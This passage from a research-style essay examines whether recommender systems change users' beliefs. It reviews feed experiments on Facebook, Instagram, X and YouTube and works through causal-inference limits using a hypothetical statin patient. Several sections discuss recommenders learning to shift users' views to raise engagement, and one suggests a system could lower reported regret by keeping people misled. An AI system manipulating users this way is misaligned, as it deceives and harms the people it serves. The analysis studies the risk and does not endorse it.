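Companies run something like an outer loop by hand when they test two versions of a feed for six months and keep the one with more engagement. By the end of the test, each version has had six months to change the users whose engagement is being compared. Krueger and colleagues did not study this, but their argument seems to carry over, and it would apply even if both versions were short-sighted. They proposed rotating learners through different copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has caused. This mostly worked in their simple tests but not in the news recommender. A standard A/B test instead keeps each user with the same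 version throughout.

### Drift without a strategy

A system can change its users by accident, even if it has no incentive to do so. The illusory truth effect works on a viewer regardless of why the videos are in his feed. If the system then adapts to the viewer's new responses, the changes can build on each other.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analyse this loop for matrix factorisation, a common method that represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers, or vector. The score of an item x for a user with vector v is

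s = v · x

and the predicted chance that the user will like it is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The system picks items at random but favours high scores, and after each response it adjusts v to make its prediction more accurate. It never looks beyond the current response.

Kalimeris and colleagues' key assumption is that people reinforce their existing leanings, so they like an item more than predicted if its score is positive and less if it is negative. The gap is largest for moderate scores and shrinks once the user has a firm opinion. At the middling sensitivity used in most of their simulations, an item with a predicted 62% chance of being liked has a true chance of about 79%. If the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the true chance rises to about 85%.

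Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the length of v then grows at every expected update, provided the items vary enough. The loop could settle only at v = 0, which represents a user with no leanings, and any small departure from that point grows. In simulations with artificial items, films and songs, the predicted chance of liking an item moved towards 1 or 0. They also simulated users with a taste for a rare kind of problematic content. The chance of recommending this content kept rising even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, because ordinary items that resembled it led recommendations towards it.

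The proof is sound, but the assumption does most of the work, because a user who is always a little more extreme than the latest prediction will never let the system settle. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, make a different assumption and get a much milder result. Leaving out the influence of friends, they have a user's opinion x, on a scale from −1 to 1, change after each click according to

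xₜ = α·x₀ + β·xₜ₋₁ + (1 − α − β)·aₜ₋₁

where x₀ is the original opinion and aₜ₋₁ is the position of the recommended item. The first term keeps pulling the user back to where he started. If α and β are both 0.4, and someone who starts at 0 clicks on nothing but items at 1, his opinion settles at one third. If he stops clicking, it returns to 0.

In their model, users can limit the drift by clicking less whenever their opinion has moved too far, although friends who keep clicking still influence them. But users can only do this if they notice the change and remember what they used to think. The patient thought he was learning about his medicine, so he would have had no reason to click less.

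Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a test on Facebook users whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. Facebook allowed this content, but some users might find it objectionable. For about 37,000 of these users, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The existing ranking had therefore been showing these users more of it than was good even for engagement. The test doesn't show whether users' tastes changed, because it measured only what they saw and how they interacted, and a lower score reduces exposure either way.

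A more recent paper, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), used real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening to simulate two years of choices with eight different recommenders, retrained every month. The simulations varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. Over time, each person's consumption became more concentrated on a few favourites at every rate tested, even when users never followed the recommendations, which shows how easy it is to blame a recommender for too much.

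Some of the narrowing must therefore come from the simulated people. When they chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered came from their own past favourites and another 40% from whatever was popular. At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often listened to more varied music than those who followed them less. On Amazon, however, several recommenders pushed everyone towards the same popular products. Researchers who tracked only heavy users of a recommender would have seen their habits narrow and might have blamed the recommender, even though the habits of people who ignored it were narrowing too.

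### What would count as evidence

The main objection to this argument is that it rests mostly on theory and simulation. No public study has shown a deployed recommender learning to change people's beliefs as a strategy for raising engagement. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, originally wrote that the side effects of optimising for engagement included political radicalisation. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence linking recommenders directly to concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". The evidence on filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes isn't much firmer. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, call it mixed and complain that almost every paper seems to use different definitions.

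There are also reasons to expect the strategy of changing users to be rare. A single item usually changes a person very little, the effect fades, and the extra clicks may come weeks later, after the person has seen thousands of other items. It would be hard for a learning algorithm to connect those clicks to the item that caused them. Short-term changes, such as making someone angry for the rest of the session, would be much easier to learn.

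Suppose the patient watches twice as many statin videos in week six as in week one. The system might have discovered an interest he already had, or his legs might have got worse. The videos might have changed him, though the system would have recommended them whether or not they did, which is drift. Or the system might have recommended them because changing him raised its later reward, which is strategy. All four explanations would produce much the same viewing log.

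*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how researchers can mistake a change in the system for a change in the user, even in a randomised experiment. A recommender that rarely shows a certain category gets little information about whether a user likes it. If researchers temporarily add that category to his feed, the system learns from his responses about a taste he already had. His feed can then stay different after the intervention ends, which changes what he clicks on even if his preferences never changed. To rule this out, researchers could survey both groups away from the platform, or give them the same feed afterwards, chosen by a system that has no record of the experiment.

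Distinguishing strategy from drift requires the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. A company could retrain the same algorithm with a horizon of one step, or with a simulated user whose opinions cannot change, and check whether the recommendations differ. If only the original system showed certain users items with a low expected immediate reward, that would suggest strategy but not prove it, because systems also show unpromising items to collect data on what people like. But this exploration should taper off once the system has enough data on a user, and in the simulation the right-wing articles came after the profiling phase.

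Such a pattern would show only that the system gained from some later change in users' behaviour. To show that it gained by changing users' beliefs, the company would also have to randomly assign users to the two systems and ask them factual questions before and after.

The distinction between drift and strategy matters most for choosing a remedy. Researchers have proposed estimating shifts in advance and penalising them, or giving systems no credit in training for rewards that come through changing the user. Removing that credit addresses strategy, but a short-sighted system that gains nothing from changing the patient could still show him all forty videos. Outsiders without access to the training code can sometimes randomise people's feeds and survey their beliefs, but drift and strategy could produce the same results.

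## Experiments that switch feed algorithms on and off

Since 2020, researchers have randomised the feeds of tens of thousands of people on Facebook, Instagram and X and then surveyed their political attitudes. Most of these experiments removed something, such as the ranking algorithm or a type of post, and found no detectable change in attitudes. One experiment also switched an algorithm on for people who had not been using one, and their attitudes changed.

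### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on several experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the text, and registered their analysis plans before they had the data. Participants responded to an invitation at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 people consented, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The experiments changed participants' feeds for about three months.

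Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' political knowledge or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side.

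Switching people to a chronological feed did not fully remove the influence of algorithms. Iyer reports that these people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them swapped one algorithm for another. They also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic.

A second experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. The share of news from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, and people saw less political news overall. There was no detectable change in polarization or in people's judgements of whether factual claims were accurate. Participants without reshares knew less about recent news, apparently because they had been getting real news from reshares as well as dubious news. It is unclear whether Facebook users in general would also know less without reshares.

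Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that people live in echo chambers. For part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, they lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. They used the strongest reduction that wouldn't leave some feeds nearly empty. Users in the control group saw an average of 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, out of 267 in total. Users in the treatment group saw an average of 92 out of 255.

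Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes after the election, including affective polarization, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. They also looked at subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or poor digital literacy, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

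The results are precise, but the change in political content was small. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. If the same was true of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. The number of posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation fell by only 0.62 a day, so the experiment was a weak test of whether misinformation affects beliefs. Participants also reacted at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have offset some of the change.

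Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes his conclusion that the changes to people's feeds did not reduce polarization. His conclusion fairly summarizes the results, but they do not rule out an effect from years of using Facebook, because every participant already used the platform when the experiments began.

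### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While the experiments were running, Meta was also changing the ordinary Facebook feed. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. These measures altered the feed that the control group was using, but Guess and colleagues did not report them.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some of that gap may therefore have come from the emergency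 measures.

If the chronological feed's share of content from untrustworthy sources is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59, or 41% lower. If the measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been 78 without them, or 22% lower than the chronological feed's. But the measures could have covered at most a little over half of the three months, so the difference without them would be closer to 32%. This rough estimate is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and most of the measures have no public dates.

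The dispute most weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from untrustworthy sources. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, but that finding comes from comparing a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that, for part of the study, showed unusually little untrustworthy content. More generally, Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed until the study ends.

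### Taking untrustworthy sources away

The Meta experiment closest to the question of false beliefs is *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026), which studied sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes the results in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, untrustworthy sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

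For three months, the researchers then hid posts by these sources from half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, whose exposure to them fell by roughly 70%. On Facebook and Instagram alike, they measured ten outcomes, such as how far people accepted false claims and how well they could separate true claims from false ones, and found no detectable change in any of them. They also found no measurable change among people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand, though the estimates for this group are less precise.

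This is evidence against the idea that flagged sources were sustaining many people's false beliefs in late 2020, but Rizoiu gives several reasons not to take it much further. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and the emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in the control group's feed. A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so forty honest testimonies about statins and muscle pain would have stayed in both groups' feeds. Unflagged but misleading stories stayed too, and Allen, Watts and Rand estimate that stories of this kind did far more than flagged ones to discourage vaccination.

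The experiment also tests whether beliefs fade when their source disappears, which is different from whether the source created them. In the warehouse experiments, people kept reasoning from the paint and gas cylinders even after accepting a correction. Someone who came to believe a false claim in 2018 could easily still believe it after three months without reminders, particularly if nobody had corrected it.

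Observational evidence is consistent with the experiment. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity in two studies, one of the 2020 election and one of the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. But Garrett did not randomise anything, and two people who use Facebook equally often can see very different posts.

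### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without X's cooperation. In 2023, users could choose between a "Following" tab, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and a "For you" tab, where an algorithm reordered posts and added some from other accounts, so the researchers only had to pay people to stay on one tab.

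The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. In July, 6,043 people completed a first survey, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. About seven weeks later, 4,965 completed a second survey. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Because the assignment didn't depend on which feed people had been using, the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. In each group, they could compare people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the same one.

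| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of policy priorities and views on current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 s.d. | +0.02 s.d. (not significant) |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
| View that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point (not significant) |
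| Priority for issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 s.d. | 0.00 s.d. |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 s.d. | −0.06 s.d. (not significant) |

These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people who didn't stay on their assigned feed. If scores on the index followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. About 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who switched the algorithm on.

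If switching the algorithm off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so the experiment can rule out a reversal of that size. The difference between the columns is therefore not just that one effect passed a significance test and the other narrowly missed it.

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts 3% more likely. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which fits a system that selects for engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's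 *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the shift could be a by-product of selecting for engagement and might go in a different direction in another country.

### Why switching off might not undo it

Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people keep following the accounts the algorithm showed them. For example, a user on the "For you" tab sees posts from a conservative activist, likes them and follows the account. The activist's posts then also appear in the chronological feed, so the user still sees them after switching the algorithm off.

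Several measurements fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who hadn't. Posts from conservative accounts were also 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched it on, and those feeds depend only on whom people follow. People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in the kinds of account they followed.

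But the groups behind these figures are small. 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. The comparison is between two groups of about 280 people, so a difference of 3.7 points is about ten people. The measurements of feed content after the experiment come from 599 people, most of whom had probably started on the algorithmic feed.

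The researchers didn't randomise which accounts people followed either, so people whose views were already shifting might have followed conservative accounts because of the shift. No participant switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, a sequence that would test the explanation directly. The researchers instead infer persistence by comparing people who switched the algorithm on with other people who switched it off.

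Compliance is another weak point. For most of the sample, the researchers relied on self-reports, and 85% said they had stuck to the assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran the extension, 89% were on the assigned feed when it checked, but the check covered only that moment. Lapses would normally make both effects look smaller, so they could hide a modest effect of switching the algorithm off but are unlikely to explain the effect of switching it on.

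The more serious problem is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were better educated and slightly older than the others, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter. Someone who deliberately avoids recommended posts might react to them differently from someone who has never touched the setting. If so, part of the asymmetry would come from differences between the people rather than from the order in which they used the two feeds.

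The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample is too small to be sure. About a fifth of participants dropped out between the surveys, at almost the same rate in both assigned groups. The researchers estimated how much selective dropout could bias the results and concluded that it didn't explain them.

### Bots and slanted recommendations on YouTube

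The main difficulty in studying YouTube has been separating what the algorithm recommends from what users seek out, which viewing logs alone can't do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to address this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024).

In one YouTube study, bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them as that user. Some bots then kept watching what the user watched, while others picked from the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two groups measures the effect of the user's own choices. On average, the bots that followed the rule watched less partisan content than the real users, and the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside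 the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage took longer.

This is good evidence that YouTube's algorithm was not steering most people towards partisan videos in the period studied, which came after the company had changed its recommendations in 2019. Because the method uses bots, it measures only exposure, not changes in belief. It also takes the user's history as given, so if recommendations had shaped a person's tastes over the previous five years, the method would count those tastes as the person's own.

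Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. They randomly gave people either balanced recommendations or recommendations slanted towards one side of a political issue. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slant had limited effects on policy attitudes. The researchers controlled the recommendations completely, which none of the experiments on live platforms could do. However, people used the site only briefly, and a feed that changed someone's views slightly each day for six weeks could easily have no detectable effect in a short session.

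### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Length | Treatment | Main outcomes | Effect on attitudes or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users | 3 months | Chronological feed | Polarization, political knowledge | None detected |
| No-reshares experiment, as Iyer describes it | Some of the 193,880 who consented | 3 months | No reshared posts | Polarization, news knowledge, accuracy of factual claims | Less news knowledge among participants; otherwise none detected |
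| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | A third less content from like-minded sources | Eight measures, including belief in false claims | None detected; effects of 0.12 s.d. ruled out |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Nearly 16,000 Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | About 70% less content from untrustworthy sources | Ten measures per platform, including belief in false claims | None detected |
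| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 X users | 7 weeks | Algorithmic feed | Policy priorities, views on current news, polarization | 0.12 s.d. more conservative; no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 X users | 7 weeks | Chronological feed | The same | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 people | Short sessions | Slanted recommendations | Policy attitudes | Limited |

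X and Facebook differ in how much political content they show, which probably matters. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. The classifications aren't identical, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Changing the ranking therefore affects far more political content on X than on Facebook, where most posts aren't about politics. But differences between the platforms can't explain why switching the algorithm off on X had no effect.

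The results depend partly on which outcome is measured. Neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment changed affective polarization or party loyalty. People form these attachments over many years, so a few weeks of different posts may not be enough to shift them. However, the trial in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) did change affective polarization by moving hostile posts up or down. Feeds have more room to influence opinions about new events, and the X experiment did change opinions about recent ones, such as the investigations into Trump.

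The results are also closer than the headlines suggest. The effect on X was 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more, but they could not rule out an effect of 0.04 for every outcome. The studies measured different outcomes, so this comparison is loose, but a small effect on both platforms would fit much of the data.

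Duration does little to explain why the live experiments got different results, because the shortest one found an effect and the others didn't. But all of them were too short to show long-term effects. Three months is a small part of the time most participants had spent on Facebook, and neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment shows what happens to someone over five years.

Prior exposure looks like the best explanation for the asymmetry. The two halves of the X experiment used the same platform, survey and seven weeks, and differed mainly in which feed people had been using before. The Meta experiments all resemble the half that showed no effect, since they altered or removed parts of a feed that people already had. Nyhan and colleagues raise the same possibility. For ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, and they note that increasing it might have a larger effect.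 They found no sign that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but they had no group of new users to compare.

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform also provide some evidence. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, around the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm, so we would expect an effect if the persistent-follows explanation is right. But leaving also removes friends, groups and everything else there, so these experiments can't show that the follows were responsible.

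The evidence that prior exposure matters still depends heavily on 1,206 people who had chosen an unusual setting on one platform in one summer. A stronger test would recruit new users, randomly assign their first feed, and switch half of each group to the other feed a few months later.

### What the surveys asked

These studies mainly measure attitudes. The X experiment shows that a feed algorithm can change what people favour, but not that it made their beliefs less accurate. The Meta experiments included questions about false claims and found no change in the answers, but the changes they made to feeds either reduced people's exposure to misinformation or left most of the misleading content in place. None of the live experiments randomly assigned people to see a larger amount of plausible misinformation to test whether they came to believe it, and there are ethical reasons not to.

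None of the studies tracks people from a false belief to a decision they later regret. If the patient who watched the statin videos had been in one of the Meta experiments, researchers would have asked him about the election, not his medicine. The survey would have ended in December, when he might still have been pleased with what he had learned, and the researchers would not have contacted him again after his heart attack.

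## Why later regret is hard to trace to the recommender

Suppose a researcher called the patient after his heart attack, and he said he regretted stopping his statin and blamed the videos. His answer would not show that the recommender was responsible, because he might have stopped anyway when his legs ached. The videos may also have misled several other patients who never found out.

### Where the signal gets lost

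A recommender receives a click within seconds, but the patient discovered his error two years later, by talking to a cardiologist off the platform. By then the company had retrained its model many times on newer clicks. Nothing in his log marked the forty videos as a mistake, and because he had finished them and returned to watch more, he appeared to be a satisfied viewer.

People also forget where they learned things. On the Chinese short-video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. At that rate, the patient's feed would have shown him about 16,800 videos in six weeks, and the statin videos would have been one in 420 of them. Two years later he may remember the claim about statins but not whether it came from a video, a neighbour or a newspaper.

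These losses multiply. Suppose the videos cause 100 patients to stop taking the drug, and 30 of them learn within two years that the claim was exaggerated. If 15 of those 30 remember that videos persuaded them, and five of the 15 tell the company, it receives five complaints about 100 bad decisions. These numbers are invented, but a real count of complaints would also miss people like the other 70, who still believe the claim.

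The five complaints are also a skewed sample. A patient who stops the drug and has a heart attack hears the truth from a cardiologist, while one who stops it and has no heart attack may never discuss it with anyone. A video that persuades viewers to distrust doctors could produce fewer regrets than a milder one, because its viewers would be less likely to find out that it misled them. A recommender trained on later feedback could therefore reduce reported regret by keeping people misled.

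Surveys that ask users what they regret can recover some of the missing reports. But even a patient who correctly blames the platform can't tell which ranking decision was at fault. The series as a whole may have been necessary to persuade him, but if the system had left out any one of the 40 videos, the other 39 would probably have persuaded him anyway.

### From an average to one patient

Suppose 6% of patients who see the videos stop taking their statin within a year, compared with 4% of similar patients who don't see them. On average, the videos raised the share who stopped by two percentage points. But a patient who saw the videos and stopped wants to know how likely it is that he would have kept taking the drug without them.

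Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, or PN. If the exposed and unexposed patients are truly comparable, and exposure raises the share who stop, then PN lies between two limits:

lower limit = [P(stop | exposed) − P(stop | unexposed)] ÷ P(stop | exposed)

upper limit = the smaller of P(stop | exposed) and P(continue | unexposed), ÷ P(stop | exposed)

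Here the lower limit is 0.02 ÷ 0.06, or one third, and the upper limit is 0.06 ÷ 0.06, or 1. The range is so wide because very different populations can produce the same two percentages. Here are two possible populations of 1,000 patients:

| Type of patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with or without the videos | 40 | 0 |
| Stops only if he sees the videos | 20 | 60 |
| Stops only if he doesn't see the videos | 0 | 40 |
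| Continues either way | 940 | 900 |

In both populations, 60 patients stop if everyone sees the videos and 40 stop if nobody does. The videos were necessary for 20 of the 60, or one third, in population A and for all 60 in population B. No randomised experiment, however large, could distinguish the two populations, because nobody can live through the same year with both feeds.

Population B is far-fetched, but a weaker version of it is plausible. A man who was about to stop taking his drug without telling anyone might see an alarming video, ask his pharmacist about it and stay on the drug at a different dose. If the videos keep k patients in every 1,000 on the drug, PN is (20 + k) ÷ 60, so ten such patients per 1,000 would raise it from one third to one half. PN equals one third only if the videos never prevent anyone from stopping. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", and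 researchers seldom state it when they present the lower limit as the probability of causation.

This matters in court, where a plaintiff usually has to show that something more likely than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, meaning that the exposed group suffers the harm more than twice as often as the unexposed group. When the groups are comparable, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that PN is above one half, but PN can also be above one half when the relative risk is lower. The relative risk for the statin videos is 1.5, so the patient would fail the courts' test even if PN were 70%.

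A worried patient might skip half his doses instead of stopping a drug entirely. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes like this, which have several ordered levels. It also gives tighter limits when exposure can push people in only one direction.

The patient most regrets the heart attack, which is one step further removed from the videos than stopping. Suppose 10% of patients like him have a heart attack within two years of stopping, compared with 8% of those who continue. If stopping never prevents a heart attack, one in five of the heart attacks among those who stopped would not have happened if they had continued. Suppose also that the videos never prevent anyone from stopping, and that stopping is equally dangerous for those who stopped because of them and those who would have stopped anyway. Then, of every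 fifteen patients who saw the videos, stopped and had a heart attack, all could sincerely blame the videos, but only one (a third of a fifth) would have avoided the heart attack without them.

### The recommender chooses who is exposed

These calculations assume that the exposed and unexposed patients are comparable, but recommenders tend to make the two groups different. A ranking model predicts who will watch a video about statins and muscle pain, and people whose legs hurt are an obvious audience. Those people are also more likely to stop the drug whatever they watch. Some viewers may already have stopped and be looking for reassurance.

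Suppose half of all patients see the videos, and 5% of these viewers would have stopped anyway because more of them have aching legs. Of the other half, 4% still stop. If the videos never prevent stopping, they were necessary for only one sixth of the viewers who stopped, half the earlier figure. Selection can also raise the figure, to one half if the viewers are unusually careful about their health and only 3% would have stopped anyway.

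Nobody can observe the 5% or the 3% directly. Tian and Pearl show how to correct for the missing number, still assuming no prevention, by adding a term to the lower limit:

correction = [P(stop | unexposed) − P(stop if nobody were exposed)] ÷ P(exposed and stop)

An experiment that removes the videos from a random group's feeds can estimate the share of people who would stop if nobody were exposed. If 5% of viewers would have stopped anyway, that share is 4.5%, the average of 5% and 4%. The correction is (0.04 − 0.045) ÷ 0.03, or minus one sixth, which lowers the estimate from one third to one sixth.

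The other quantities come from records of who normally sees the videos and who stops. When exposure isn't effectively random, neither the experiment nor the records alone can narrow the range of possible values for PN, so researchers need both. They could instead adjust for differences between viewers and non-viewers, such as age and past searches. But a platform's records probably don't include how much a person's legs hurt or whether he already doubted his doctor.

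### How a large effect becomes a tiny one

Even estimating the average effect takes a large experiment. A common rule for comparing two percentages is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

where n is the number of people needed in each group, p is the average of the two percentages and δ is the difference between them. With that many people, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. To detect the difference between 4% and 6%, they need 16 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0004, or 1,900 patients per group.

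That assumes everyone in one group sees the videos and nobody in the other does. Pushing misleading medical videos at patients would be unethical, so a real experiment would more likely remove the videos from one group's feeds and leave the other's unchanged. If only a tenth of the patients with unchanged feeds see the videos, 4.2% of that group stop, compared with 4% of the other group. The difference is a tenth as large, so the experiment needs nearly a hundred times as many people.

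| What the experiment compares | Rates | Difference | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping, when everyone in one group sees the videos | 4% and 6% | 2 points | 1,900 |
| Stopping, when a tenth of one group sees them | 4% and 4.2% | 0.2 points | 157,000 |
| Reported regret, if one in ten who stop reports it | 0.40% and 0.42% | 0.02 points | 1.6 million |

Nyhan and colleagues' study of 23,377 Facebook users would have been far too small for the second comparison, even if every user had taken a statin. For the third, researchers would have to follow over three million statin patients for years.

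*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* gives an example of this dilution. In 2022 the platform tried to reduce late-night use with short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For one week, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a treatment group made up of a random tenth of users. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the treatment group and 100,000 from the control group. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. About a third of the whole sample never opened the app during those hours, so the reminders could not have affected them.

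The videos were meant to reduce app use, but total use was 2.18% higher in the treatment group than in the control group. That implies an increase of about 13.5% among people who received a reminder only because of the experiment. The larger figure is the difference in use divided by the difference in exposure, which was 16.2 percentage points. Dividing also enlarges the margin of error by the same factor, so it can't make up for a study being too small.

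A platform can do better by recording which users in both groups would have received the videos under the ordinary ranking, then comparing only those users. In the statin case, the researchers would need 1,900 patients per group who would have received the videos, so they would start with about 19,000 statin patients per group instead of 157,000. Outsiders without access to the ranking system usually can't do this, because they don't know what it would have shown to people whose feeds they changed.

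### Other users and creators

All of these designs assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect other users. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and recommenders make it likely because they train on everyone's data. If users in the treatment group watch a video more, the system may rank it higher for the control group too. The two groups' feeds then become more alike, and the measured effect shrinks. Interference was probably a small problem in the sleep-reminder experiment, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and the platform changed very little of their feeds. The researchers still treat their estimates as lower bounds.

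Creators' responses to ranking are a bigger problem. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, and so gradually change what is available to everyone. Suppose a platform tests a ranking that demotes alarming health videos on 1% of its users. A creator who makes such videos loses at most 1% of his audience and carries on. If the platform introduced the same ranking for everyone, he might lose most of his audience and start making something else, a benefit the test would miss.

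Experiments that compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one can miss the algorithm's effect on what people post. Both groups in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X saw posts by people who had spent years learning what did well on an algorithmic platform. If that experience had made the posts more misleading, both groups would have been affected, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Clementson concludes that mixed findings on short-term persuasion are compatible with serious harm to the supply of information.

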